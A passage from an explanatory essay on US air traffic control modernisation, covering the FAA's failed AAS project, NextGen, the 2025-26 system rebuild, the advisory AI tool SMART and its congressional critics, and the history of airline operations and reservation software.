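| Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item | Connect en route centres to radars, weather processors and other outside systems | In use at all 20 continental centres by 1994 |
| Initial Sector Suite System (ISSS) | Give en route controllers new workstations and computers, linked to the existing main computer, called Host | Scaled back in 1994 and renamed Display System Replacement |
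| Terminal Advanced Automation System | Re-equip terminal facilities | Cancelled in favour of a separate project, STARS |
| Tower Control Computer Complex | Re-equip towers | Never completed |
| Area Control Computer Complex | Replace Host and help controllers find direct, conflict-free routes | Never completed |

The later parts depended on hardware and software from ISSS, so a delay there held up nearly everything else. Airlines also had to wait longest for what they most wanted, the route-finding software in the last part, which was to provide most of the savings in fuel and time.

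The FAA first expected AAS to cost $2.5 billion and to be finished in 1996. When IBM signed the contract in 1988, the estimate was $4.3 billion, with completion in 1998. Some accounts give $4.8 billion for 1988 because they include supporting work. The FAA raised its estimate to $5.9 billion in late 1993, and in March 1994 an FAA task force expected a cost of $6.5 billion to $7.3 billion if nothing changed. *Air Traffic Control* (1997), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, put the last estimate before the restructuring at $7.6 billion, three times the original, with delays of eight years or more.

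### Why the software was hard to write

The fullest account of the project's troubles is *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), a GAO official's testimony to a House subcommittee in April 1994, two months before the restructuring. Li ranked the software among the most complex in the world. It had to carry out hundreds of functions in cycles lasting seconds, and data not processed within their cycle expired. An airliner at cruising speed covers a mile in about seven seconds, so a late position report can mislead a controller.

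The software also had to detect its own failures and recover from them without losing data. That requires keeping up-to-date copies of everything the controllers and radars have entered, and making the copies takes time, which is scarce in a system with deadlines every few seconds. The FAA wanted 99.99999% reliability, according to Hilburn, Squires and colleagues in *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, a case study for systems engineers. If that means the share of time the system works, it allows about three seconds of failure a year.

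The FAA also could not switch the system off for maintenance. Controllers had to be able to keep working while technicians installed new software, or while the system rebuilt its database after a major failure. Almost six years after signing the contract, the FAA still had not decided how to do this. The solutions it had discussed with IBM would have cost about $350 million.

The changeover is a separate problem that requires extra software, much of which becomes useless once the new system has fully replaced the old one. While the two systems run side by side, both need the same radar data and flight plans, and controllers have to train on the new system while still staffing the old one. Neighbouring centres, which may not change over for years, must be able to hand aircraft to the new system and take them back. The first live use generally comes at a quiet hour, with the old system ready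 to resume, so the old system needs a record of every instruction controllers have given since the switch.

The old equipment must also keep working until the delayed replacement is ready. In 1994 the FAA faced a $60 million bill for new electronics to drive its existing radar screens, because the screens would have to last longer than planned.

### The state of the project in 1994

By then ISSS was about three years late, and the task force thought it would probably be delayed another 20 months. IBM had recently passed a stability test that required the software to run for 25 hours on 62 consoles, and it ran for 49. But the contract called for 210 consoles to run continuously. Even if nothing went wrong in those 49 hours, the calculation used earlier for aircraft software gives only 95% confidence that the system would fail less often than about once every 16 hours.

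IBM also had almost 2,100 open trouble reports on the ISSS software. It classed roughly 800 of them as emergencies, obstacles to testing or high priorities, although the FAA's manager for ISSS thought that only 400 had to be resolved before formal tests. Any large program has many known faults, so the number alone does not prove much. The software's volatility, which the task force put at about 100%, is more worrying. Volatility is the proportion of a program that developers have to add, change or delete to meet the requirements, and each change can introduce new faults and invalidate earlier test results.

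### Why the project failed

Li blamed an overambitious plan, weak oversight and changing requirements. The FAA and IBM both underestimated the work and agreed to costs and dates they could not meet. The FAA was then slow to notice how little progress IBM was making. In 1992 a government review recommended adding people to monitor software development, and the FAA added two.

According to Hilburn and colleagues, the developers skipped or shortened tests and then wrote new software on the assumption that the earlier software worked. The FAA made more than 500 changes to the requirements for ISSS in 1990 alone. As a result, IBM had to rewrite 150,000 lines of code at a cost of $242 million, or about $1,600 a line. The FAA had expected to pay about $500 a line, which was already five times the industry average.

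The FAA was slow to decide what electronic flight strips should look like, and the dispute over them was long. Controllers use the paper versions to track each aircraft and its instructions. In 1993, the FAA gave up most of its plan to merge facilities. It then had to redesign the terminal system, at a cost of about $100 million, and spend about $350 million on some 170 other systems for the terminal facilities that would now stay open.

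These causes are hard to separate because a project that tries to replace everything takes many years, and in that time traffic, budgets and the agency's plans change, which produces new requirements. A smaller project would have given the FAA fewer requirements to change.

Some reformers, who wanted a separate corporation to run air traffic control, instead blamed inadequate funding and federal procurement rules. Li rejected both explanations. His answer on funding is convincing, because Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the just over $2.9 billion that administrations requested for AAS, and had held some money back because the project was already in trouble. He also argued that the rules for choosing a contractor could not have caused cost increases that came after the FAA had chosen one. This is less convincing, because the way an agency buys something affects what bidders promise.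 Much of the software work was on a cost-plus contract, under which the government paid more as the schedule slipped.

British experience supports him, though. Under its own procurement rules, Britain bought software derived from IBM's AAS work for its new control centre at Swanwick, which opened in January 2002, more than five years late.

AAS is therefore poor evidence that regulation slows change in safety-critical industries, because IBM never had a finished system for anyone to approve. The FAA was the customer. It wrote the requirements and would have decided whether to accept the result. Relaxing the approval process would have put unfinished software into control centres sooner. The FAA was already planning to accept the first version of ISSS before testing whether it could run without interruption, and GAO urged it to wait.

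Critics of government can still find some support in this project. A public agency demanded seven nines of reliability (99.99999%), which some engineers believed no system had ever achieved. The FAA also had no competitor that could take its business when it could not decide what to do about flight strips. That lack of competition fits Marc Andreessen's complaint about monopolies much better than his complaint about rules.

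### Smaller projects in place of AAS

In June 1994 the FAA split what remained into smaller projects. GAO later calculated that the FAA had salvaged about $1.1 billion of the $2.6 billion, in laboratory facilities, hardware and software, and wasted the other $1.5 billion. One participant told the business technology magazine Baseline that AAS might have been "the greatest failure in the history of organized work".

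The reduced version of ISSS worked. By 2000 all 20 continental en route centres had new workstations and displays, still connected to the old Host computers. Replacing the screens before the main computers delayed many of the benefits, but it let engineers prove one large change at a time.

Host kept running for another fifteen years. Its successor, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), was due at the end of 2010 under a $2.1 billion contract with Lockheed Martin. Problems at the first sites were serious enough that controllers went back to Host, and AIN's *Eram Development Is Reminiscent of Failed AAS Program* (2013) compared the two programs. The FAA finished installing ERAM in 2015. STARS, the replacement for the terminal system, was slow too. By the time it entered service at Philadelphia in 2002, the FAA had spent more than $1 billion on it, mostly on development. Dividing the work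 allowed the FAA to finish it, but progress was still slow.

### NextGen

In 2003, before the main computers had been replaced, the government launched a broader programme, the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen). Its planners wanted to move from ground radar and voice radio towards satellite navigation, digital messages and more automation. The FAA had spent a little over $14 billion on NextGen by fiscal 2022. The often-quoted cost of $36 billion appears to be an estimate for the whole programme, including private investment.

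NextGen gave controllers more precise aircraft positions through satellite-based surveillance, introduced navigation procedures that allow shorter routes, and let controllers in many towers send clearances as text. But AVweb's *What Happened?*, a history of the programme, reports that by the end of 2024 it had delivered only about 16% of its expected benefits. The figure is low partly because benefits accumulate for as long as the equipment is in use. The change in the forecast is harder to excuse. In 2013 the FAA expected as much as $199 billion in benefits by 2030, but by 2024 it expected $63 billion by 2040.

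The Transportation Department's inspector general, who had issued 50 reports on NextGen since 2006 (AIN, 2025), attributed the fall to late deployment, economic changes and airlines' uneven adoption of the necessary cockpit equipment. An airline that buys the equipment early gains little until controllers can use it and other airlines have it too. It therefore makes sense for each airline to wait, even if all of them would benefit if they bought the equipment at the same time. AAS had less of this problem because the FAA owned most of what it was replacing.

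Paper flight strips also remained in use. The programme to replace them in towers fell behind schedule, and some airports are now waiting until 2030. The FAA cut the number of airports in the programme by nearly half, while costs rose by more than 20%.

### The Brand New Air Traffic Control System

By 2024 the FAA considered 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. Spare parts and people who understood the old technology were becoming scarce. In May 2025 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a rebuild called the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July, and in December the FAA chose Peraton, a Virginia defence contractor, to coordinate the work under a $1.5 billion contract.

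In its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025), the FAA promised a new system by the end of 2028, including 5,170 network connections, 27,625 radios, 462 voice switches and 612 radars. It listed automation, the software that tracks aircraft and helps manage traffic, among the main categories of work. But in *Air Traffic Control Systems* (September 2026), GAO found that only the first phase has to be finished by December 2028, and that phase mostly covers communications, surveillance and weather equipment. The second phase, which most resembles AAS, will replace the automation software at a cost of about $10.2 billion, excluding buildings, and the FAA had no start or completion date for it.

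The first phase has moved fast by the FAA's standards. The agency had replaced 35% of its copper telephone lines by December 2025 and about half by May 2026. In November 2026 the network contractor put the figure above 70%. If those percentages all measure the same thing, the FAA is roughly on course to finish by its target of the third quarter of 2027. Other work has much further to go. Fischer, Inman and colleagues (2026) reported in *The BNATCS State of Play* that by April the FAA had installed a little over 40 new voice switches and introduced electronic flight strips in 17 towers.

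The FAA still depended on thousands of copper lines in 2025, although fibre-optic cable is decades old and needed no scientific breakthrough or new kind of certification. It has replaced them quickly since Congress paid for the work and political leaders made it a priority, and it plans to modernise its voice radios nine years earlier than it once intended. Much of the earlier delay must therefore have come from a lack of money or urgency, even though GAO was right to reject underfunding as the cause of the AAS failure.

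Speed has also created risks. GAO found that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the programme's lifetime cost and was using 11,389 project schedules with no master schedule. Different projects therefore plan installations at the same site, generally without coordinating them to limit disruption to controllers. The Transportation Department only partly agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix this. Nearly thirty years earlier, GAO had found that the FAA's cost estimating failed five of six requirements for reliable estimates and partly met the other.

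Peraton's contract was supposed to prevent a repeat of AAS. The company gets a fixed profit of 3% and can earn another 6% for finishing on time and within budget. In August 2026, however, Politico reported that FAA officials were considering reducing its role. According to *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (Ryan, 2026), one of Politico's unnamed sources said the company had done almost no work, but also blamed the FAA for obstructing it. Another said the FAA had kept control of individual projects. The FAA and Peraton both insisted that the programme was making progress, and the FAA said it had neither penalised nor formally warned the company. If the sources are right, the bonus is a weak incentive, because Peraton cannot speed up work it does not control.

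### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 a network failure forced the FAA to halt departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that instability had spread across 17 of the 22 en route centres. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the stop did not directly cause all of them.

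The upgrade itself seems to have contributed. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, said two types of router were incompatible and a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Messages then overloaded the network. Years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility. Juniper, the router's manufacturer, said its device had worked as the installer had configured it, though Juniper's owner also had a stake in the explanation. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, blamed a badly installed fibre line. Duffy called L3Harris's monitoring "woefully insufficient" and asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate the company.

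L3Harris pointed out that it had moved thousands of sites and connections to fibre, largely without interrupting service. That is a good record, and leaving old copper in place would also have been dangerous. But one circuit was apparently enough to disrupt most of the country, so even a low rate of mistakes per site may be too high.

Duffy used the failure to ask for more money. ABC News' *Duffy asked for $50B for air traffic control after ground stop* (2026) traced how the request changed. In 2025 his department wanted $20 billion on top of the original $12.5 billion. In September 2026 Bedford told Congress that about $10 billion would be enough. Duffy asked for $30 billion later that month, then raised this to $50 billion on the night of the ground stop. Not all of the increase is a cost overrun, since about $10 billion would reportedly go towards renovating passenger terminals.

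Senators from both parties questioned the request at a hearing on 2 December. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control* that Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, had her own estimate of $48 billion. She objected that Duffy had sent Congress a page-and-a-half letter instead of a plan. "You cannot tear up the old system before the new one works," she told him. She also asked about President Trump's remark that Duffy was under orders to put "as little as you can" into maintaining the existing equipment. Duffy replied that Trump wanted to avoid half-measures, and agreed to supply a detailed cost breakdown and a master schedule.

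The hardest decisions concern the second phase. The FAA wants a single platform to replace both ERAM and STARS, according to *Air Traffic Management of the Future* (2026), an article by the FAA contractor Leidos. Bedford has told Congress that computing now spread across 350 facilities will move into one cloud-based system, which he expects to be more resilient. A shared system would remove many awkward handovers between facilities and give engineers fewer versions to maintain. It could also let one fault reach every controller, unless the FAA keeps independent backups and changes over in stages. Bedford also wants software to resolve conflicts between flights before they leave the gate. SMART, an AI tool introduced in 2026, is intended for this kind of planning, which can begin while controllers keep using ERAM and STARS to separate aircraft in the air.

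## An AI tool for managing US air traffic, introduced in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) to help manage traffic at the three main airports around Washington. Fifty days later, on 10 November, it extended SMART nationwide, to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. ERAM took years to reach them all. SMART's fast rollout seems to be evidence against the idea that safety-critical industries change slowly, but the strength of that evidence depends on which part of air traffic control SMART has changed.

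### What SMART does

SMART runs in the cloud and combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It predicts when and where runways or airspace will have more flights than they can handle, and recommends other routes, departure times or orders of arrival. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026) cites a manager at Thales, which competed to build SMART, as saying that the FAA wanted predictions from six months to a few hours ahead.

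People at two levels can stop a recommendation from SMART. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), a team of FAA specialists in Washington checks the recommendation and passes it to the facility concerned, where controllers may still refuse it. SMART is therefore advisory and sends no instructions to aircraft.

### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

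Controllers separate aircraft minute by minute. En route, they normally keep them at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other at cruising speed close a five-mile gap in about twenty seconds, so a controller has to notice the problem and turn one of them well before they are that close.

Traffic managers work hours ahead, comparing the number of flights expected in an area with the number its controllers can handle, a job known as flow management. If thunderstorms are likely to close half the routes into New York at five o'clock, managers may hold some flights at their departure airports, ask for bigger gaps between aircraft, or reroute some flights. Specialists at the FAA's Command Center in Virginia do this for the whole country, and traffic management coordinators do it within each center.

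A bad flow plan usually causes delays, because controllers who get too many aircraft can slow them down, put them in holding patterns or refuse to take more from neighbouring controllers. But flow management also affects safety, because a controller handling many aircraft has less attention for each one. A forecast that underestimates a line of storms could overload several controllers at once.

SMART is a flow management tool. The FAA says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated and that the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. When Duffy spoke in April of acting up to two hours before a conflict happens, as Travel Tomorrow reported, many people feared that AI would replace controllers, and he had to deny it. Some of this alarm probably came from the word "conflict", which to a controller means two aircraft about to get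 too close, but in descriptions of SMART often means too many flights scheduled for the same place and time.

### The builder, the contract and the trial

Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, already had a similar product in use. Alaska Airlines began using its Flyways software in 2021 to suggest routes to dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the dispatchers were sceptical until they saw the results. Delta, United, the US Army and the US Air Force have since worked with the company.

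Alaska Airlines says Flyways saves it tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since a Boeing 737 burns around 800 gallons an hour, so cutting 10,000 hours would save about eight million gallons. If the fuel figure is right, Flyways saves about two gallons a flight.

Doing the same job for the whole country is harder. An airline can judge a route by how it affects its own flights, but the FAA has to consider whether a shortcut for one airline takes up airspace that another needs.

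The Air Current reported in April that Bedford was leading the project personally and that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. On 22 June, the FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) a single contract with Air Space Intelligence for both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). FMDS is to become the technological backbone of the Command Center. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, which is often quoted as the price of SMART but covers both systems.

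The airlines' trade association welcomed the award. But according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, airlines still did not know after about three months of near-weekly meetings whether controllers would use the tool, whether to train their own staff on it, or whether they could opt out. They also worried that the FAA would use it to cancel or reschedule flights to relieve bottlenecks. They calmed down when officials said the first use would be limited.

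Bedford had promised a 90-day test before any wider rollout. *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026) reported three days before the launch that national deployment was expected by 2028. The FAA first added the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, then the rest of the country. The national extension came forty days before 20 December, when a 90-day test starting at the launch would have ended. The FAA has not published a report on tests before or after the launch.

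### The dispute with Congress

On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. Their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) said they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports, and that several sources had told them frontline staff got a few days' notice or none. They objected to the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025. They also cited research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendation, especially when overworked. This matters because SMART's safeguards depend on people rejecting its bad advice.

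In the letter, the lawmakers asked whether anyone had signed a safety risk assessment, whether the FAA had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and what result would make the 90-day evaluation a success. They also asked whether staff could override a recommendation after their local managers had accepted it, and whether anyone recorded such overrides. They cited a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" and therefore requires testing, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. It is arguable whether a planning tool belongs in that category, so they asked for the department's written decision.

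Days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to review the tool. They feared that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Hallucination, or inventing facts, is mainly a fault of language models, and the FAA has not said publicly which kinds of model SMART uses. A conventional forecasting program would be more likely to mispredict the weather or traffic than to invent facts.

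In *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, Shepardson (2026) reported Duffy's reply that SMART is essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers will always control the airspace. His department added that the software only produces scheduling recommendations for specialists to consider. These statements answer the fear that AI would direct aircraft, but not the questions about testing, training and notice.

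The controllers' union has objected to the process more than to the idea. In April its president, Nick Daniels, said SMART was about preplanning and that humans would still separate airplanes. By November the union was saying that the FAA had not consulted it on the design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

After the national extension, 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked for the data the FAA had used to validate it and the agency's plans for an outage. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story, reports that they also cited claims of retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. They set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment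 publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

The second letter also mentioned the ground stop of 13 November, which came three days after the extension. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, and the router fault described earlier would explain the failure without it. All the letter's signatories were Democrats, and some may have been glad of the chance to criticise a favourite project of a Republican administration. But an FAA safety engineer could reasonably ask the same questions about validation.

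### What the FAA has measured

The FAA has released one set of results. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights from its launch to 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. A common estimate puts the cost of operating an airliner, including fuel, at roughly $100 a minute, so the airlines saved about $180,000. The contract averages $73 million a year, although nobody should expect a short trial to pay for itself.

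The reroutes amount to fewer than four a day, out of the around 44,000 flights the FAA handles. The agency has not explained how it calculated the savings. A shorter route than the one in the flight plan does not always prevent a delay, since the aircraft may arrive early and wait for a gate. Controllers also give pilots shortcuts without AI, so some of these flights might have saved the time anyway.

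No published figures show whether SMART has reduced delays overall or made controllers' work easier, which were two of the main reasons for buying it. The FAA has not said how many recommendations its staff rejected. It gave The Dallas Morning News an example of a faster route for a cargo flight into Dallas-Fort Worth but did not identify the flight.

### Why it spread so quickly

SMART's coverage spread much faster than its use. Extending it to 22 centres seems mainly to have let specialists in Washington send recommendations about more airspace. The FAA did not have to install new consoles in 22 buildings or switch off controllers' existing software, the work that made AAS and ERAM so slow. The seven weeks also exclude the five years in which airlines had already been using Flyways.

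The advisory role also reduced the evidence needed. If all 180 reroutes went without trouble, the calculation used for failure-free hours supports a claim of fewer than about one bad reroute in sixty. That may be enough for a tool whose mistakes normally waste a few minutes and whose users can ignore it, but it would be far too weak for software that separates aircraft.

The International Federation of Airworthiness has compared SMART unfavourably with ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that went through 15 years of research and verification. But ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be seconds away, so it needed far more proof than a route-planning tool like SMART, even if the FAA has been too hasty.

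Still, many advisory tools have spread slowly. NASA's *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* describes an earlier program that helped the coordinators in a single centre plan the flow of arrivals. It went into trials in the mid-1990s and took roughly a decade to reach all the continental centres. It was harder to install because engineers had to connect it to the old computers at each site, but it also had no FAA administrator personally pushing it.

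Political will seems to explain much of the timing. As of April 2026, the first version of SMART was due in 2027, and as of September, national deployment was due by 2028. Both came early, perhaps partly because the FAA launched something smaller than it had first described. That would also fit what it told the airlines in September.

It is harder to judge whether the FAA checked less than it should have. No outside regulator had to approve SMART, because the FAA runs the service and decides for itself whether a planning tool is ready. The FAA's safety manual for air traffic services, the *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), provides for a preliminary assessment of how rigorously a change must be analyzed, so a short analysis might have been proper. Cutting into the 90-day test is more troubling, because the FAA chose that period itself and has not explained why 50 days were enough.

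Most likely, the tool's advisory role made a quick launch possible and political pressure set the date. The quality of the checking is still unknown. The safety assessment, if there is one, could resolve much of the uncertainty. If engineers signed it before 21 September, gave sound reasons for a low hazard rating, and tested the tool with bad data and during outages, then the advisory role mostly explains the speed. If officials waived steps or overruled staff who wanted more time, the speed came partly from weaker checking. GAO or the House transportation committee could examine those records. Johnsson expected the committee to look harder at SMART if Democrats won the House, which they did. They take control in January 2027.

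FMDS should provide another test of why SMART was introduced so quickly. It has the same contractor, contract and political backers as SMART, but the Command Center will depend on it for daily operations. If FMDS takes years, political will alone cannot explain SMART's speed, and it mattered a great deal that SMART had little to replace.

Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reported that the FAA had also used part of the SMART platform to follow a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in real time and monitor the hazard area, and that it was exploring AI for certifying new aircraft. Monitoring a rocket's hazard area is closer to a safety-critical task than choosing departure times. If the FAA can add several functions of that kind within months, with good evidence that they work, SMART will become a much stronger counterexample.

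## Software companies and the running of an airline

Whatever SMART recommends, each airline still decides which of its flights to cancel and which aircraft and crews will fly the rest. The software for this work doesn't operate the flight controls, and most of it needs no certification. But it has to work within operational constraints, the physical, legal and staffing limits that a running service must always meet. Every flight needs an airworthy aircraft and a rested, qualified crew at the same gate, and one long delay can leave them in different cities.

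### How a delay becomes a cancellation

In the United States, Part 117 of the aviation regulations limits how long airline pilots may be on duty, counted from when they report for work until they park after their last flight. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* gives the limits for crews without a relief pilot. Pilots who start between 7 a.m. and noon may work 14 hours if they have one or two flights, 13 hours for three or four, and 11.5 hours for seven or more. Pilots who start at 2 a.m. may work only nine hours.

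Suppose a crew reports in Chicago at 11:00 for four flights, so its duty must end by midnight. A storm in Memphis then holds the aircraft on the ground for two and a half hours. The crew makes up some of the time by shortening each later stop from 60 minutes to 40.

| Flight | Schedule | After the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago to Memphis | 12:00–14:00 | 12:00–14:00 |
| Memphis to Chicago | 15:00–17:00 | 17:30–19:30 |
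| Chicago to Tulsa | 18:00–20:00 | 20:10–22:10 |
| Tulsa to Chicago | 21:00–23:00 | 22:50–00:50 |

The last flight would now end 50 minutes after the limit. Under the FAA's *§ 117.19 Flight duty period extensions*, the captain and the airline may add up to two hours if both agree and something unforeseen happens before takeoff. They may add more than 30 minutes only once before the crew's next long rest, so a crew that did this two days ago might have to stop. A letter from the FAA's lawyers confirms that a captain who declines the extension and does not fly has complied with the rules.

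The aircraft also needs a maintenance check in Chicago that night, before a round trip at 07:00. At 19:30, the airline has to decide whether to cancel the Tulsa round trip. If it cancels, it loses two flights, but the aircraft gets its check and is ready in the morning. If it sends the aircraft to Tulsa and the captain agrees to work late, it loses no flights.

If the captain refuses in Tulsa and the airline has no spare crew there, the aircraft stays overnight without its check. The pilots need ten hours of rest, so they cannot report again until after eight, and the airline has to find mechanics in Tulsa or send some. As an indirect result of the storm, the airline cancels three flights, the one back to Chicago and both legs of the next morning's round trip.

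If the airline counts only flights, going to Tulsa is better unless the captain is more than two-thirds likely to refuse. But that count leaves out how many people are on each flight and where they would be stranded. The airline can improve its odds by asking the captain before the aircraft leaves Chicago, although a captain who agrees at eight may be too tired by eleven.

One person can work this out on paper for one aircraft. A large airline operates thousands of flights a day, and in a bad storm hundreds of such choices compete for the same spare crews, mechanics and gates. Computers are good at this kind of problem if they have correct information about where everyone is.

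### Flytenow and the legal test for an airline

Flytenow, a website launched in early 2014, tried to avoid most of this by leaving the flying to private pilots. American private pilots generally may not carry passengers for pay, but they may split the cost of fuel, oil, airport charges and aircraft rental with passengers who have a common purpose in making the trip. Pilots used to find such passengers through notices on airport bulletin boards, and Flytenow let them do so online. For one flight in a small Cessna, described in ABA Journal's *National Pulse*, each person's share was $200.

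Flytenow asked the FAA whether its service was legal, and in August 2014 the agency said it was not. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that answer in December 2015 in *Flytenow, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Pillard, 2015).

The case depended on the definition of a common carrier, which the FAA had set out in 1986. A common carrier holds itself out to the public as willing to transport people or property, from place to place, for compensation. A common carrier needs an operating certificate, and its pilots need commercial licences.

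Flytenow argued that a passenger's lawful share of the costs was not compensation. The judges disagreed, because the rule on cost sharing is an exception to a ban on compensation, so the payments it permits are still compensation. Flytenow also argued that its pilots were not offering flights to the public, since only members could search for flights and a pilot could turn anyone down. But anyone could become a member by filling in an online form, and under the FAA's definition an occasional refusal does not make a service private.

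A private pilot can therefore share costs with a limited group, but cannot offer the same deal to everyone on the internet. Pillard thought that an email among friends would probably be acceptable, and the ruling left in place a 1976 FAA opinion that allowed some bulletin-board notices. She drew the distinction because passengers are at risk if they assume that a pilot they find on a public website has a commercial pilot's experience and credentials.

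A prominent warning about the pilot's licence would have been a much less burdensome way to deal with part of that risk. It would not have made the flights safer, though, and private flying is far more dangerous than airline travel. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported Flytenow's appeal, objected that common carriers have traditionally had to accept all customers, which Flytenow's pilots did not. The judges did not rule on that argument because Flytenow raised it too late. The ABA Journal reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By then Flytenow had long since shut down because of the FAA's answer.

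Approval was the obstacle here, since the website worked and its users wanted it. European rules let private pilots advertise cost-shared flights online, and a similar site, Wingly, started there at about the same time. The fact that such a product is legal in Europe but banned in the United States supports Andreessen's argument.

### ITA Software, Air Canada and Google

ITA Software, founded by computer scientists from MIT, had already succeeded with airlines when it tried to replace their reservation systems. Its fare-search program, QPX, found flights and prices for many airline websites and for travel sites such as Orbitz and Kayak. In September 2006 Air Canada hired ITA to build and run a complete new reservation system. Fasken, a law firm that worked on the contract, wrote in *Air Canada signs outsourcing agreement with ITA Software* (2006) that the system was due to be in use across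 the airline by early 2008.

Besides taking bookings, the new system, Polaris, was to control which seats were on sale, check passengers in, support airport staff, track frequent-flyer miles, and rebook people and bags after a disruption. It also had to exchange information with Air Canada's partners in the Star Alliance.

Xconomy's *ITA Software* (2008), a profile of the company, shows why airlines might want new reservation software. All four main reservation systems still relied on code that IBM had written in the 1960s. Jeremy Wertheimer, ITA's co-founder, repeated an industry story about an airline that asked for a fourth cabin class and was told it would cost at least $100 million, because the program was so thoroughly built around three.

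Wertheimer also acknowledged that an airline adopting Polaris would have to change almost all its processes. Airlines had often moved from one mainframe to another, but none had moved from a mainframe to a system that ran on PC hardware. One of ITA's engineers was working on how to install new software while the system was running, without slowing it down. The FAA had struggled with much the same problem in AAS.

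In August 2009, with Polaris well over a year late, Air Canada suspended the project. It wrote off C$67 million and avoided spending another C$40 million on the changeover in 2010, FlightGlobal reported. The airline kept its old IBM system for several more years. It also kept ITA's fare-search software, which an ITA spokeswoman estimated made up between 10% and 25% of the project.

Air Canada had just announced a heavy quarterly loss when it ended its reservation system agreement with ITA. An ITA customer quoted in Travel Weekly's *Air Canada ends ITA res system pact* thought the decision had more to do with the airline's finances than with ITA's work. That is probably right, but it also mattered that the old system still worked. An airline can nearly always postpone replacing a reservation system for another year, which it can't do with buying fuel.

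Google agreed to buy ITA for $700 million in 2010 and completed the purchase the next year. In 2012 the reservation system finally went into service at Cape Air, a regional airline based in Massachusetts. PhocusWire's *Google now providing airline reservations system to regional carrier Cape Air* lists the airline's fleet as 64 Cessnas, generally with nine passenger seats, and two larger aircraft. The project took eight months and involved about 300 people from the two companies.

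Cape Air was small, but its reservation system still had to communicate with those of JetBlue, American, United and travel agents. Cranky Flier's *Cape Air's Reservation System Transition to ITA Was So Good* explains that the airline sold its tickets in only a couple of time zones, so it could shut down the old system at night and start the new one before customers woke up. Air Canada has no such quiet hours because it has flights and customers around the world.

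The software seems to have worked well. Writing for Google in *One year later*, Orciuch (2013) reported that after a year it had handled 130,000 flights and Cape Air had received 464 improvements. At the launch, Wertheimer had answered doubts about such a small first customer by saying "Wait for the next one", but Cape Air was still the only customer when Google stopped offering the system to new airlines later in 2013. Skift's *Google and ITA Software abandon airline reservations business* reports that Google kept QPX, Google Flight Search and Hotel Finder.

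Lack of aviation experience doesn't explain this very well. WestJet, another Canadian airline, took a write-down of about $30 million on a reservation system from Travelport, an established travel-technology supplier. Cape Air later moved to Amadeus, the largest supplier of such systems. Air Canada did the same in November 2019, thirteen years after signing with ITA, but The Logic's *Problems in Air Canada's reservation system may not be fixed for months* reported that the faults might last until the following May.

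No safety regulator blocked the change either. Airlines hesitated because each would have to risk its whole business on a new system for benefits it could put off, and each preferred that another large airline go first. Fare search was much easier to sell because an airline could add it to its website without replacing the systems behind it.

### Southwest in 2022 and Delta in 2024

A severe winter storm in December 2022 disrupted every large American airline, but most recovered within days. Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. Muntean and Isidore (2023) reported in *Southwest hit by record $140M fine for holiday service meltdown in 2022* that the cancellations made up nearly half the airline's schedule over the holiday period.

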